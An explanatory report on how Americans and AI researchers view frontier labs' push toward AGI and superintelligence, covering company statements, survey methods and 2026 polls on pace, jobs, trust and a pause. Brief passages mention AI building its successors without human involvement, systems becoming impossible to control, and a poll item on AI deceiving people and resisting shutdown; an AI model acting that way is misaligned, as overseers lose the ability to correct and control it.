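# What the public and AI scientists think of the race to build AI that can replace people

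## What the surveys ask about and how they are made

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that performs about as well as a capable person across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Some of them name AGI or superintelligence as their goal. Critics call this effort a race to replace people. A human-replacing system, in their sense, could do most or all of the work people do, rather than only assist them.

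Researchers have surveyed AI scientists about AI that can replace people for about a decade, and pollsters now regularly ask the public about AI. How useful the answers are depends on the exact questions and on who was reached.

### What the companies say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because such systems must do paid work better than people, an assistant would fall well short. The definition covers what a machine can do, but not whether employers would use it in place of people. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), OpenAI has since shifted its emphasis, and new principles from its chief executive, Sam Altman, deal less with a future AGI and more with present questions of power.

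OpenAI's more recent target is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), the company reports strong progress towards this system, which would work "under human supervision". It says it has already built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By its own count, OpenAI's research organisation in mid-August used 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) for every workday of human labour.

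Taken together, OpenAI's measurements for now fit "assist" better than "replace", although the figures above look like replacement well under way. People stepped in at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI calls the measurements preliminary, and outsiders cannot easily check them.

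An automated AI researcher would take over only one occupation, but the effects would go further because that occupation produces better AI. Researchers call the resulting loop, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, recursive self-improvement. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that this is "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes the company as saying that each version of Claude, its AI model, might build the next "without human involvement". Anthropic presents this as a possibility and a danger, not as a plan.

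Anthropic describes its aims loosely in *Making AI systems you can rely on* as "safely guiding the world through a technological revolution", which does not commit the company to any particular machine. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more specific about where he thinks the technology is going when he wrote in January 2026 that AI would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything", as reported in Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*.

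Meta says openly that it wants superintelligence and that it does not want to replace anyone. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promises every person a system that helps them pursue their own goals. He claims that others in the industry instead want to direct superintelligence "centrally towards automating all valuable work".

### The dispute over the word "race"

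Some of the strongest statements that this is a race come from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned in September 2026. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (making AI systems do what their makers intend) at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger but defended Anthropic as "trying its best". The post *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* quotes an open letter, signed by 1,400 staff at frontier companies, about the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

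Amodei (2026) concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a commercially driven "race to the bottom" can make AI's risks more acute. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI. He concludes that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly.

He also uses the word favourably. His "race to the top" is a contest over safety, and in a sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He describes a more modest mechanism, in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits choose Anthropic because of it and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies take an interest in the practice. He admits a tension, because the method works best for the company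 in the lead, and being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He also rejects a pause, partly on the ground that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is itself an argument about a race between states.

Other writers use "race" to mean ordinary business competition, which could happen even if no company cared about AGI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a race "to win market share and attract investor cash" and thinks Anthropic is currently winning it.

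The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, goes further. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), it asserts that the leading companies "have openly declared they are 'racing'" to expert-level or superhuman AI. The company statements quoted here are weaker. In its charter, OpenAI describes a "competitive race" late in AGI development as something to avoid, but doesn't announce that it has joined one. It also promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. So there is good evidence that the companies compete hard and that some insiders think the competition is dangerous, but not that the companies have openly declared a race.

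The companies dispute the other half of the phrase, "to replace people". OpenAI says in *Built for broad benefit* that the human role becomes more important as AI improves, because people will set direction and decide what is worth doing. In his August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg writes that "invention, not automation" will be superintelligence's greatest contribution, and he predicts that employment will grow over time. He argues, as quoted in CBS News' *5 takeaways from Zuckerberg's essay on his vision for superintelligence*, that companies may shrink while their number grows, so that many small firms employ as many people as a few large ones did. He cites past technological change as evidence for this forecast.

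Zuckerberg in effect rejects the charge on behalf of Meta but makes it against his competitors. He wants to build a system with abilities "beyond human capacity", which is much the same machine his critics describe, but he disagrees with them about who would direct it and what it would be for. He also thinks the danger is real if others get their way. In a passage quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Mark Zuckerberg Warns Against AI Power Concentration As META Launches Muse Glimmer*, he expects a much harder transition if the "labs focused on automating knowledge work lead".

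*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a more thorough objection from outside the industry. They argue that AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and that better models do not change the economy by themselves. People first have to build useful products, and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, during which people can keep control and much of human work can shift towards supervising AI. If they are right, companies may sincerely intend to build AI that replaces people but fail to do so soon, and end up selling tools instead.

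### Four questions that headlines run together

"Americans oppose the AI race" could report an answer to any of these:

1. Are companies trying to build human-replacing systems?
2. Will they succeed, and if so, when?
3. Should anyone build such systems?
4. Is the pace of development right?

A person's answer to one of these questions is a poor guide to their answers to the others. Someone who thinks AGI is impossible may still think AI is moving too fast, because of chatbots in schools or a data centre nearby. Someone else may want superintelligence for medical research, but ten years later than the companies do. Amodei expects AI to surpass people, thinks companies should build it and rejects a pause, but wants a slower pace. A poll that offered him only "support" or "oppose" would miss most of these views.

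Most surveys cover whether AI that can replace people will be built, whether it should be, and how fast development should go. The Future of Life Institute, for instance, asked 2,000 US adults when they expected expert-level and superhuman AI, whether anyone should develop them, and how fast. The institute describes companies as "racing" in its commentary on the poll, but that is not one of the poll's findings. Few pollsters ask whether companies are trying to build such systems, and the answers show what the public has noticed about the companies' aims. The companies' own documents and spending are better evidence of those aims than anyone's opinion.

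Forecasts of when AI will succeed are especially sensitive to how success is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites a large survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. It was 2116, 69 years later, for the similar-sounding "full automation of labour", when people could build machines to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Sarma and colleagues add that a change of framing can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

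A related problem is that many polls of the public never mention human-replacing systems. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed US adults in February and March 2026 for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asked about AI's effect over ten years on areas such as the economy, medical research and household bills, about regulation and data centres, and about respondents' worries for their own jobs. None of the questions mentions AGI or superintelligence. The answers are good evidence of what people think about AI as they ordinarily encounter it, but only indirect evidence of whether they think anyone should build a machine that could do nearly everyone's work.

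### How pollsters find respondents

Pollsters cannot interview every adult, so they question a sample. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, as when the pollster draws home addresses at random. Random selection makes people's chance of being invited unrelated to their opinions, which justifies generalizing from a thousand people to a whole country.

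Drawing a new random sample for every survey is expensive, so many organisations randomly select a standing panel once and then regularly send its members online questionnaires. Annenberg used a panel of this kind. Other pollsters use an opt-in panel, a pool of people who volunteered to take online surveys, often for small rewards. Nobody knows how likely a given adult was to end up in such a pool. Opt-in panels are a particular concern for surveys about AI because their members may well be more comfortable with technology than other people of the same age and schooling.

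Both kinds of pollster then weight the answers so that groups with too few respondents count for more. Suppose women make up 51% of adults but only 45% of a sample. The pollster multiplies each woman's answer by 51/45, or about 1.13, and each man's by 49/55, or about 0.89. Annenberg weighted on age, sex, race or ethnicity, education and region, among other things. Weighting corrects imbalances in the traits the pollster adjusted for. But if technology enthusiasts are overrepresented within every age group and at every level of education, weighting by age and education won't correct that.

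Random selection has its own weak point, because people can decline. The response rate is the share of the people invited who actually answer, and with panels the losses multiply. If a tenth of the households approached agree to join, half of those stay on, and 80% of the remaining members complete a given questionnaire, the answers come from 4% of the households first approached. (These are invented figures, for the arithmetic.)

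A low response rate does no harm if the people who decline think like the people who answer. Where they differ, the result is nonresponse bias, and its size follows from a short formula:

bias = (share who did not answer) × (figure among those who answered − figure among those who did not)

Suppose 30% of the people invited to a survey respond, and 60% of them want AI development to slow down, compared with 50% of those who don't respond. The bias is the share who didn't respond multiplied by the gap between the two groups, which is 0.7 × 10, or 7 points. The poll shows 60% when the true figure is 53%. Pollsters almost never know the figure for the people who didn't respond. Inviting more people in the same way makes the estimate more precise but leaves the bias unchanged. The bias can be larger if the invitation says the survey is about AI, because people with strong views on AI have more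 reason to take part. Standing panels are partly protected from this because their members joined to answer surveys in general. Annenberg's questionnaire, for example, went on from AI to prescription drugs and Venezuela.

### A margin of error, worked through

The margin of error is how far a sample's figure would usually differ, by chance alone, from the true figure for the whole population. Annenberg reports a margin of ±3.5 percentage points at 95% confidence, which readers can check using the report's sample size of 1,330 and "design effect" of 1.68.

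If a share *p* of a simple random sample of *n* people gives some answer, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). It is largest when opinion splits evenly, at *p* = 0.5, and pollsters use that value so that one margin of error covers every question. In 95% of samples, the share falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin is 1.96 × 0.5/√*n*, or 0.98/√*n*. For 1,330 people, it would be about 2.7 points.

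But the respondents did not all count equally. When some answers carry more weight than others, the total depends more heavily on fewer people and varies more from sample to sample. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the variance, so it goes inside the square root:

0.98 × √(1.68/1,330) ≈ 0.0348, or about 3.5 points

The 1,330 weighted respondents give about as much precision as a simple random sample of 792 people. Annenberg ran the survey in two waves, of 659 and 671 people, and each wave alone has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many people.

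The 3.5-point margin of error applies only to the full sample. For the survey's 115 political independents, the margin is about 12 points if the same design effect holds. Among independents, 52% expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 47% of Democrats, but chance alone could easily have produced that difference.

More importantly, the margin of error accounts only for chance in the selection of respondents. It assumes that the people who declined resemble the people who answered. For an opt-in panel, which has no random selection, it also depends on the pollster's model of who volunteers. Nor does it account for the wording of the question or the answers on offer. Annenberg let respondents say that AI's positive and negative effects would be equal, and 32% did. If the only choices had been "positive" and "negative", many of those people would have had to pick a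 side, and the headline figure could have moved by far more than 3.5 points without any change in public opinion.

### Who counts as an AI expert

Pollsters running a national poll can use the census to see what population their sample should resemble. There is no register of AI experts, so the organisers of an expert survey have to choose a rule for whom to invite, and that rule strongly affects the result.

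Surveys of AI scientists often invite everyone with a paper at certain leading conferences. This rule is clear and hard to rig, but it brings in many people whose work is narrow and technical, and who have no special knowledge of when machines will be able to do a surgeon's or a plumber's job, or of what would happen to society afterwards. It can also miss people who work on the most advanced systems, since companies do not publish everything. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Because organisers often invite everyone who meets such a rule, chance has little effect on who is selected, and the main worry is nonresponse.

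Staff of frontier companies see systems before the public does, but they have careers and often shares at stake, and those who speak out after resigning are the ones who wanted to leave. Some researchers instead survey superforecasters, people with a strong measured record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. That record comes mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check anyone against. They also report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk, so a tighter definition of "expert" would probably not produce agreement.

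Journalists use the word "expert" even more loosely. The "five leading AI experts" in the International Business Times article are Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute and wants a hard stop on training superhuman AI; and Coxon and Hubinger. All five know a great deal about AI, but they are also on the list because each had warned of extinction. Yann LeCun, whose standing in the field is comparable to Hinton's and Bengio's, appears only as a critic who calls their percentages gut feelings. A list chosen this way shows that serious people hold the view, but not how many of their colleagues share it.

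## National polls in the United States on AI's pace and effects

At least five national polls in 2026 asked Americans whether AI is moving too fast, and in all five a majority said yes, ranging from 59% to 71%. All five questions were about AI in general, not about AI that can replace people.

### How many people think AI is moving too fast

The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, a joint venture of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability-based panel, online or by phone, between 24 and 28 September 2026. It found that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27% called the pace about right (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*).

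Fox News (2026) polled registered voters instead of all adults. In January, a Democratic and a Republican firm jointly interviewed 1,005 people selected at random from a national voter file, three-quarters of them by phone. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 59% said the *use* of AI in the United States was moving too quickly, 33% at the right pace and 6% too slowly.

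The other three polls come from two organisations. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% chose "too quickly" and 16% took the option of saying they were not sure. Pew recruits its panel at random. The Economist magazine and the polling company YouGov asked about pace in early May (Economist/YouGov (2026)) and again three weeks later (Economist/YouGov (2026)). For these polls, YouGov selects adult citizens from its opt-in panel (YouGov (2026)).

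| Poll, 2026 | Sample | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, random from voter file | 59% | 33% | 6% | – |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Adults, random panel | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | 1,549 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 71% | 27% | 2% | – |
| Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 1,604 adult citizens, opt-in panel | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
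| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults, random panel | 64% | 27% | 8% | – |

### Why the pace figures differ

The two Economist/YouGov polls are the best evidence of how answer options affect results, because the same company drew both samples from the same panel within a month. In early May it asked, "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and offered three answers. Three weeks later it asked, "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and added a "don't know" option, which 12% chose. The share saying "too fast" fell from 71% to 65%.

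The apparent drop probably doesn't reflect less concern, because the 65% is a share of all respondents, including the undecided. Among the 88% who gave an opinion, the share is 74% (65/88), slightly more than in early May. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the later question mentions only the two extremes, which may have steered some people away from "about the right pace".

The type of sample seems to make little difference to the overall figure. Pew Research Center surveyed a random sample, offered a "not sure" option, and found 63%, or 75% of those with an opinion. YouGov's volunteers gave almost the same answers when offered a similar option.

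The Fox News and AP-NORC results are harder to explain. Nearly everyone in those polls gave one of the three main answers, as in the early-May YouGov poll, yet only 59% and 64% said "too fast". The gap between AP-NORC and YouGov is 7 points, and chance would rarely produce one larger than about 4. Among people with an opinion, the share saying "too fast" ranges from 60% to 75% across the five polls, so excluding "not sure" answers widens the spread.

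The share saying "too slow" was 6% for Fox and 8% for AP-NORC, but 1% or 2% in the other three polls, which may help explain the gap. Both Fox and AP-NORC asked about AI *in the United States*, which might make some people think of competition with China. Both also did some of their interviewing by phone. Fox asked about the "use" of AI, which people may find less alarming than its advance. No pollster changed one of these features while keeping the rest the same, so this part of the gap has no firm explanation. It's safe to say that six or seven in ten Americans think AI is moving too fast, but a difference of a few points between two pollsters doesn't show that opinion shifted.

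Being surprised by AI's pace is different from disapproving of it. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% of adults said in March that AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,397 people by calling random landline and mobile numbers. The share who answered "too quickly" in Pew's poll a month earlier was 12 points higher than the share who answered "faster" in Quinnipiac's. If the two samples are comparable, at least one adult in ten wasn't surprised by AI's pace but still thinks it is too fast.

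### Expected harm

Whether a majority of Americans say they expect AI to do harm depends largely on whether the pollster offers a middle answer. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would "do more good than harm or do more harm than good" in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% said more harm while 34% said more good. NBC News asked 1,000 registered voters a similar two-sided question around the start of March. The Washington Times (2026) reported that 57% said AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% said the opposite.

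Respondents to an annual survey by Gallup and Bentley University could also say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 52% chose that answer, 39% chose more harm and 9% more good. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's question about AI's impact on the country over ten years also has a middle answer. In its second 2026 wave, with 1,320 adults in June and July, 39% expected a negative impact, 18% a positive one and 35% an equal mix. Pessimists outnumber optimists on all four questions, but they are a majority only on the two without a middle answer.

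Opinions of AI's impact differ widely by subject. Over its two waves, Annenberg asked about 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where more people expected a positive impact (57%) than a negative one (16%). At the negative end of the range, 69% expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security, and 61% expected it to harm children's safety online.

### Jobs and the companies' motives

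Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2026, 79% said so in the Gallup survey, which asked about the next ten years, and 70% in the Quinnipiac University poll, which set no period. Pew Research Center (2026) asked about the next 20 years and found that 71% expected fewer jobs and 5% expected more. Pew's 71% is lower than Gallup's figure despite the longer period, but 14% of Pew's respondents were not sure. Excluding them and the few who gave no answer, 83% expected fewer jobs.

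Majorities are smaller when polls don't ask people to predict the number of jobs. In Annenberg's summer wave, 58% expected AI's impact on employment and jobs to be negative, while 23% chose the middle answer. In an April Fox News poll of registered voters, 56% said AI hurts job creation and 21% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

Two more polls suggest that people with no firm view lean towards the less worried answers when "not sure" is missing. According to Draeger, the Economist/YouGov poll in February found that 63% expected AI to decrease the number of jobs, 12% expected no effect and 7% expected an increase, which leaves 18% who gave none of these answers. In May, CBS News (2026), also working with YouGov, asked 2,064 adults nearly the same question and reported only those three answers. This time 65% expected a decrease, 17% no effect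 and 18% an increase. The "decrease" share hardly moved, while "increase" more than doubled. This is weak evidence, because the polls were three months apart.

CBS News also asked why AI companies encourage people to use AI, a question few pollsters ask. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Smaller majorities saw scientific and medical progress, or making tasks simpler, as motives. The public broadly shares the critics' suspicion about the companies' aims, at least when a pollster lists replacement as a possible motive. The question doesn't distinguish between a company that sells software to cut a call centre's staff and one that wants to build a machine able to do nearly every job.

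### Trust and what people want from government

Few Americans trust the businesses that use AI or the people who lead its development. In the Gallup survey, 27% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked whether the people or organisations leading AI development represent respondents' interests. Only 5% said yes, while 47% said no and 46% said they didn't know enough to say. Since April 2025, the "no" share had risen by 10 points, the "don't know enough" share had fallen by 8 points, and the "yes" share had not changed.

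People are also wary of information generated by AI. In the same poll, 21% thought they could trust it most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year before. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% had little or no trust in AI.

About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers. The Los Angeles Times reports that most adults also rated economic growth as highly important, and about half rated technological innovation that way. Respondents rated each goal separately, without having to choose between them, so their answers don't show whether they would support slowing AI down when the goals conflict.

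Questions about the present amount of regulation come closer to offering respondents a choice. In Annenberg's summer wave, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% about the right amount and 8% too much. But many people who want more regulation doubt that it will work. In Fox News' January poll, 63% lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

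### What has changed since 2021

Change is visible only where a pollster repeats the same question to similar samples. The longest such series here is Pew's, which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center reports these shares:

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
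|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern in Pew's polls jumped 14 points after December 2022, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many people used a capable chatbot for the first time. Pew worded the question a little differently in 2021, but that can't explain the jump. Concern has barely changed since then, despite three years of new AI releases.

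Gallup's polls show a different trend. The share of Americans who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Gallup reports that more Americans hold this view than in past years, which is true compared with 2025 but not with 2023.

Young adults are more negative about AI than they were in 2023. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share who see more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. If Gallup's youngest group were as small as Annenberg's 213 people, each figure would have a margin of error of about 9 points, and chance might explain the 11-point rise in the last year but could hardly explain the 20-point rise since 2024. In the last year, the share of this age group expecting AI to reduce jobs also rose from 62% to 75%, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use of AI rose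 from 29% to 41%.

Quinnipiac University recorded an even larger change among all adults. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in daily life rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of the rise came from people forming an opinion, as the share without one fell from 18% to 11%. Among people with an opinion, the share expecting more harm rose from 54% to 62%.

Pew's steady results don't necessarily contradict these increases. Pew doesn't measure how strongly people feel, so someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2023 would give the same answer today even after becoming far more worried. Pew's question is also about feelings, whereas Gallup and Quinnipiac ask people to judge AI's effects.

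On jobs, all three series moved the same way:

- Pew: 64% expected fewer jobs in August 2024, and 71% in June 2026.
- Gallup: 73% in 2025, and 79% in 2026.
- Quinnipiac: 56% in April 2025, and 70% in March 2026.

This is the best-supported trend in the national polls, because three organisations with different questions and samples all found it. Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly has changed less. In Gallup's polls it rose gradually after 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27%, still somewhat above the 2023 and 2024 levels.

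Annenberg polled people in two waves in 2026, from 17 February to 20 March and from 16 June to 19 July, and 1,241 people answered both. Interviewing the same people twice removes much of the chance variation that comes from drawing a new sample. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%, but either change could be due to chance. Opposition to a new data centre in the respondent's area, however, rose from 49% to 61%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 17 points for the increase.

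Many individuals can also change their answers while the totals stay steady. Annenberg correlated people's first and second answers about AI's expected impact on the country and got 0.64, where 1 would mean that everybody kept their position relative to the others. Many people evidently don't have firm views on AI, or at least don't always report them the same way.

### Differences by party

In every poll here that compares the parties on AI's pace, Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but the size of the gap varies widely. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. The figures were 77% and 68% in an early May poll (YouGov, 2026), and 71% and 66% in a poll three weeks later (YouGov, 2026). Most Republicans said AI was developing too fast in all three polls.

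The large gap in the September poll might mean that AI is becoming a partisan issue, especially as President Trump has argued publicly against slowing it down. The only questions asked more than once with results by party show no sign of this up to July. In Annenberg's spring wave, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little to regulate AI (77% to 53%). By the summer wave, both shares had risen and the gap was 22 points (80% to 58%). It won't be clear whether something changed between July and September until the same pollster asks again.

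In two polls, independents were more negative about AI than either Democrats or Republicans. In Annenberg's summer wave, 46% of independents expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans, though with only 157 independents the difference from Democrats could be chance. In a Fox News poll in April, 64% of independents and 61% of Democrats had an unfavourable view of AI, while 53% of Republicans had a favourable one (Fox News, 2026).

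### Differences by sex and age

Women are more worried about AI than men in the polls that compare them. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned about AI, and 56% of women and 45% of men said it was moving faster than they had expected. Fox News also found women more likely than men to say the use of AI is moving too quickly.

Age is the least consistent of the three splits, and here the type of sample does seem to matter. In several polls based on random selection, young adults are the most pessimistic. Annenberg's summer wave found that 47% of those under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% of Generation Z adults, those born from 1997 onwards, expected fewer job opportunities, against 66% of baby boomers. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30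 than among those 60 or older.

Polls of YouGov's opt-in panel mostly show the reverse. In early May, 79% of people aged 65 and over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30, who were also the most optimistic age group about AI's long-term effects. A CBS News/YouGov poll found young people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. However, young people on YouGov's panel worry more than older people about AI replacing jobs that they and their families rely on.

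The polls conflict most clearly on data centres, because two pollsters asked much the same question within weeks of each other. YouGov found that 32% of people under 30 would support a data centre in their community, compared with 22% of older people. Annenberg found that 8% of people under 30 supported one, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg offered a "neither" answer, which would lower support in general but doesn't explain why the age pattern is reversed.

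A plausible reason is that young people who volunteer for online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of YouGov's sample, so even if this bias caused a 15-point error among them, the national figure would move by only 3 points. This would explain how YouGov and Pew can agree on the whole country while pollsters disagree about the young.

The Fox News poll doesn't fit this account, however. It selected voters at random, yet it also found people aged 65 and over more likely than those under 30 to say that AI is moving too quickly. Young people who register to vote may differ from those who don't. The poll is also the oldest of the five on pace, so young voters may have changed their minds since January. There is fairly good evidence that young adults expect more harm and greater job losses, but the polls conflict on whether they are more likely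 than older adults to call the pace too fast.

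## Polls on the race, superintelligence and a pause

When pollsters ask Americans about machines that would outperform people at nearly everything, most say that companies should prove such machines safe first or never build them. Very few want them as quickly as possible. Support for stopping or pausing AI development varies much more, from about a fifth to more than two-thirds in most of these polls, largely depending on the alternative the pollster offers. Campaign groups paid for several of the polls, and some of their questions favour the answer they want, but independent pollsters get similar results when they ask similar questions.

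### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The most detailed of these polls is the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults by text message and through an online panel between 29 September and 5 October 2025. It weighted the answers to match the national population and reported a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points.

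Bryson Gillette states that it selected all respondents at random, but a random draw from an opt-in panel is still a sample of volunteers. The 2.2-point margin of error does not account for weighting. With Annenberg's design effect, the margin would be 2.8 points, but the main results are lopsided enough that the difference hardly matters.

Most people have no settled idea of what superintelligence is, so respondents first read a description. "Expert-level AI" meant systems that pursue complex goals independently and perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, such as running a research project from start to finish or diagnosing patients as well as a specialist. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks, including the design of better AI. These definitions are close to what critics mean by human-replacing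 systems and superintelligence, so the answers are more useful here than answers about "AI" in general.

Both descriptions mentioned proponents who expect benefits and critics who warn of risks. The second was less balanced in that it stated that many AI researchers think superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, but left out the researchers who doubt this.

Respondents then rated possible reasons for and against building each kind of system. For expert-level AI, the most persuasive reason in favour was curing diseases, which 83% thought was a good reason to build it. The most persuasive reason against was the danger of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways, which 64% thought was a good reason not to. For superhuman AI, the top reasons on each side were almost equally persuasive, with 67% persuaded by the prospect of solving major scientific challenges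 and 66% by the danger of systems becoming impossible to control.

The main question was whether and how companies should develop each kind of system. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published ones by subtraction.

| How should it be developed? | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 17% | 30% |
| Only once proven safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Ambiguous answer | 22% | 16% |
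| Through normal business processes | about 12% | about 11% |
| As quickly as possible | 5% | 5% |
| No answer in these categories | about 4% | about 4% |

In the institute's headline result, 64% of adults oppose building superhuman AI under current conditions. Fewer than a third of adults want a permanent ban. The rest of the 64% would accept superhuman AI after a safety test, and the two groups would want quite different laws.

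In a press release from the Future of Life Institute, its president, Max Tegmark, claims that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This seems to count everyone except the 5% who chose "as quickly as possible" in the institute's survey, including people who would leave superhuman AI to normal business processes and people with no clear view. The institute also describes the 5% as the only supporters of fast, unregulated development, but answers to another question in the same survey suggest there are more. Among people who scored low on a test of AI knowledge, 39% supported "unrestricted development". These low scorers made up 15% of the sample, so the supporters among them alone amount to about 6% of adults.

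That question was one of a series, and respondents could support as many approaches as they liked. According to the Future of Life Institute, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until AI is proven safe. These shares add up to 137%, so at least 37% of adults supported both, although they are different policies. Regulating AI like software also drew more support than the pause. Many respondents evidently endorsed caution in general without choosing between ways of achieving it.

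The institute also reports that people who know more about AI are more wary of it. Among high scorers on the knowledge test, 72% wanted superhuman AI delayed or banned, compared with 49% of low scorers. This result is partly circular, because the test asked whether AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, and counted "yes" as correct. Anyone who believes that has an obvious reason to want a delay. However, people who called their own knowledge advanced or expert were overrepresented among those content with development under current conditions.

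### Whether people know what the companies want

Bryson Gillette told respondents that Meta and OpenAI had said they intend to build superhuman AI. This may have been news to many Americans. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024) reports on a nationally representative survey of US adults by the research firm Public First, published in May 2024. In that survey, 44% said they had not been aware that leading AI laboratories were trying to create a superintelligence, and only 23% thought that trying to create one was a good idea.

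In 2024, the true share of people who didn't know was probably above 44%, because people don't like to admit ignorance to a pollster. It may well have fallen since. At the time, 13% of Americans described themselves as regular users of a chatbot such as ChatGPT, and Meta hadn't yet published its superintelligence manifesto. The 23% figure is just as old, and some of the other 77% may have been unsure rather than opposed.

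Low awareness affects every poll on superintelligence, because people who first hear of the companies' plans from a questionnaire can only react to its description of them. People understand even the basic terms differently. In the same Public First survey, 28% believed that an AI as smart as a human already existed.

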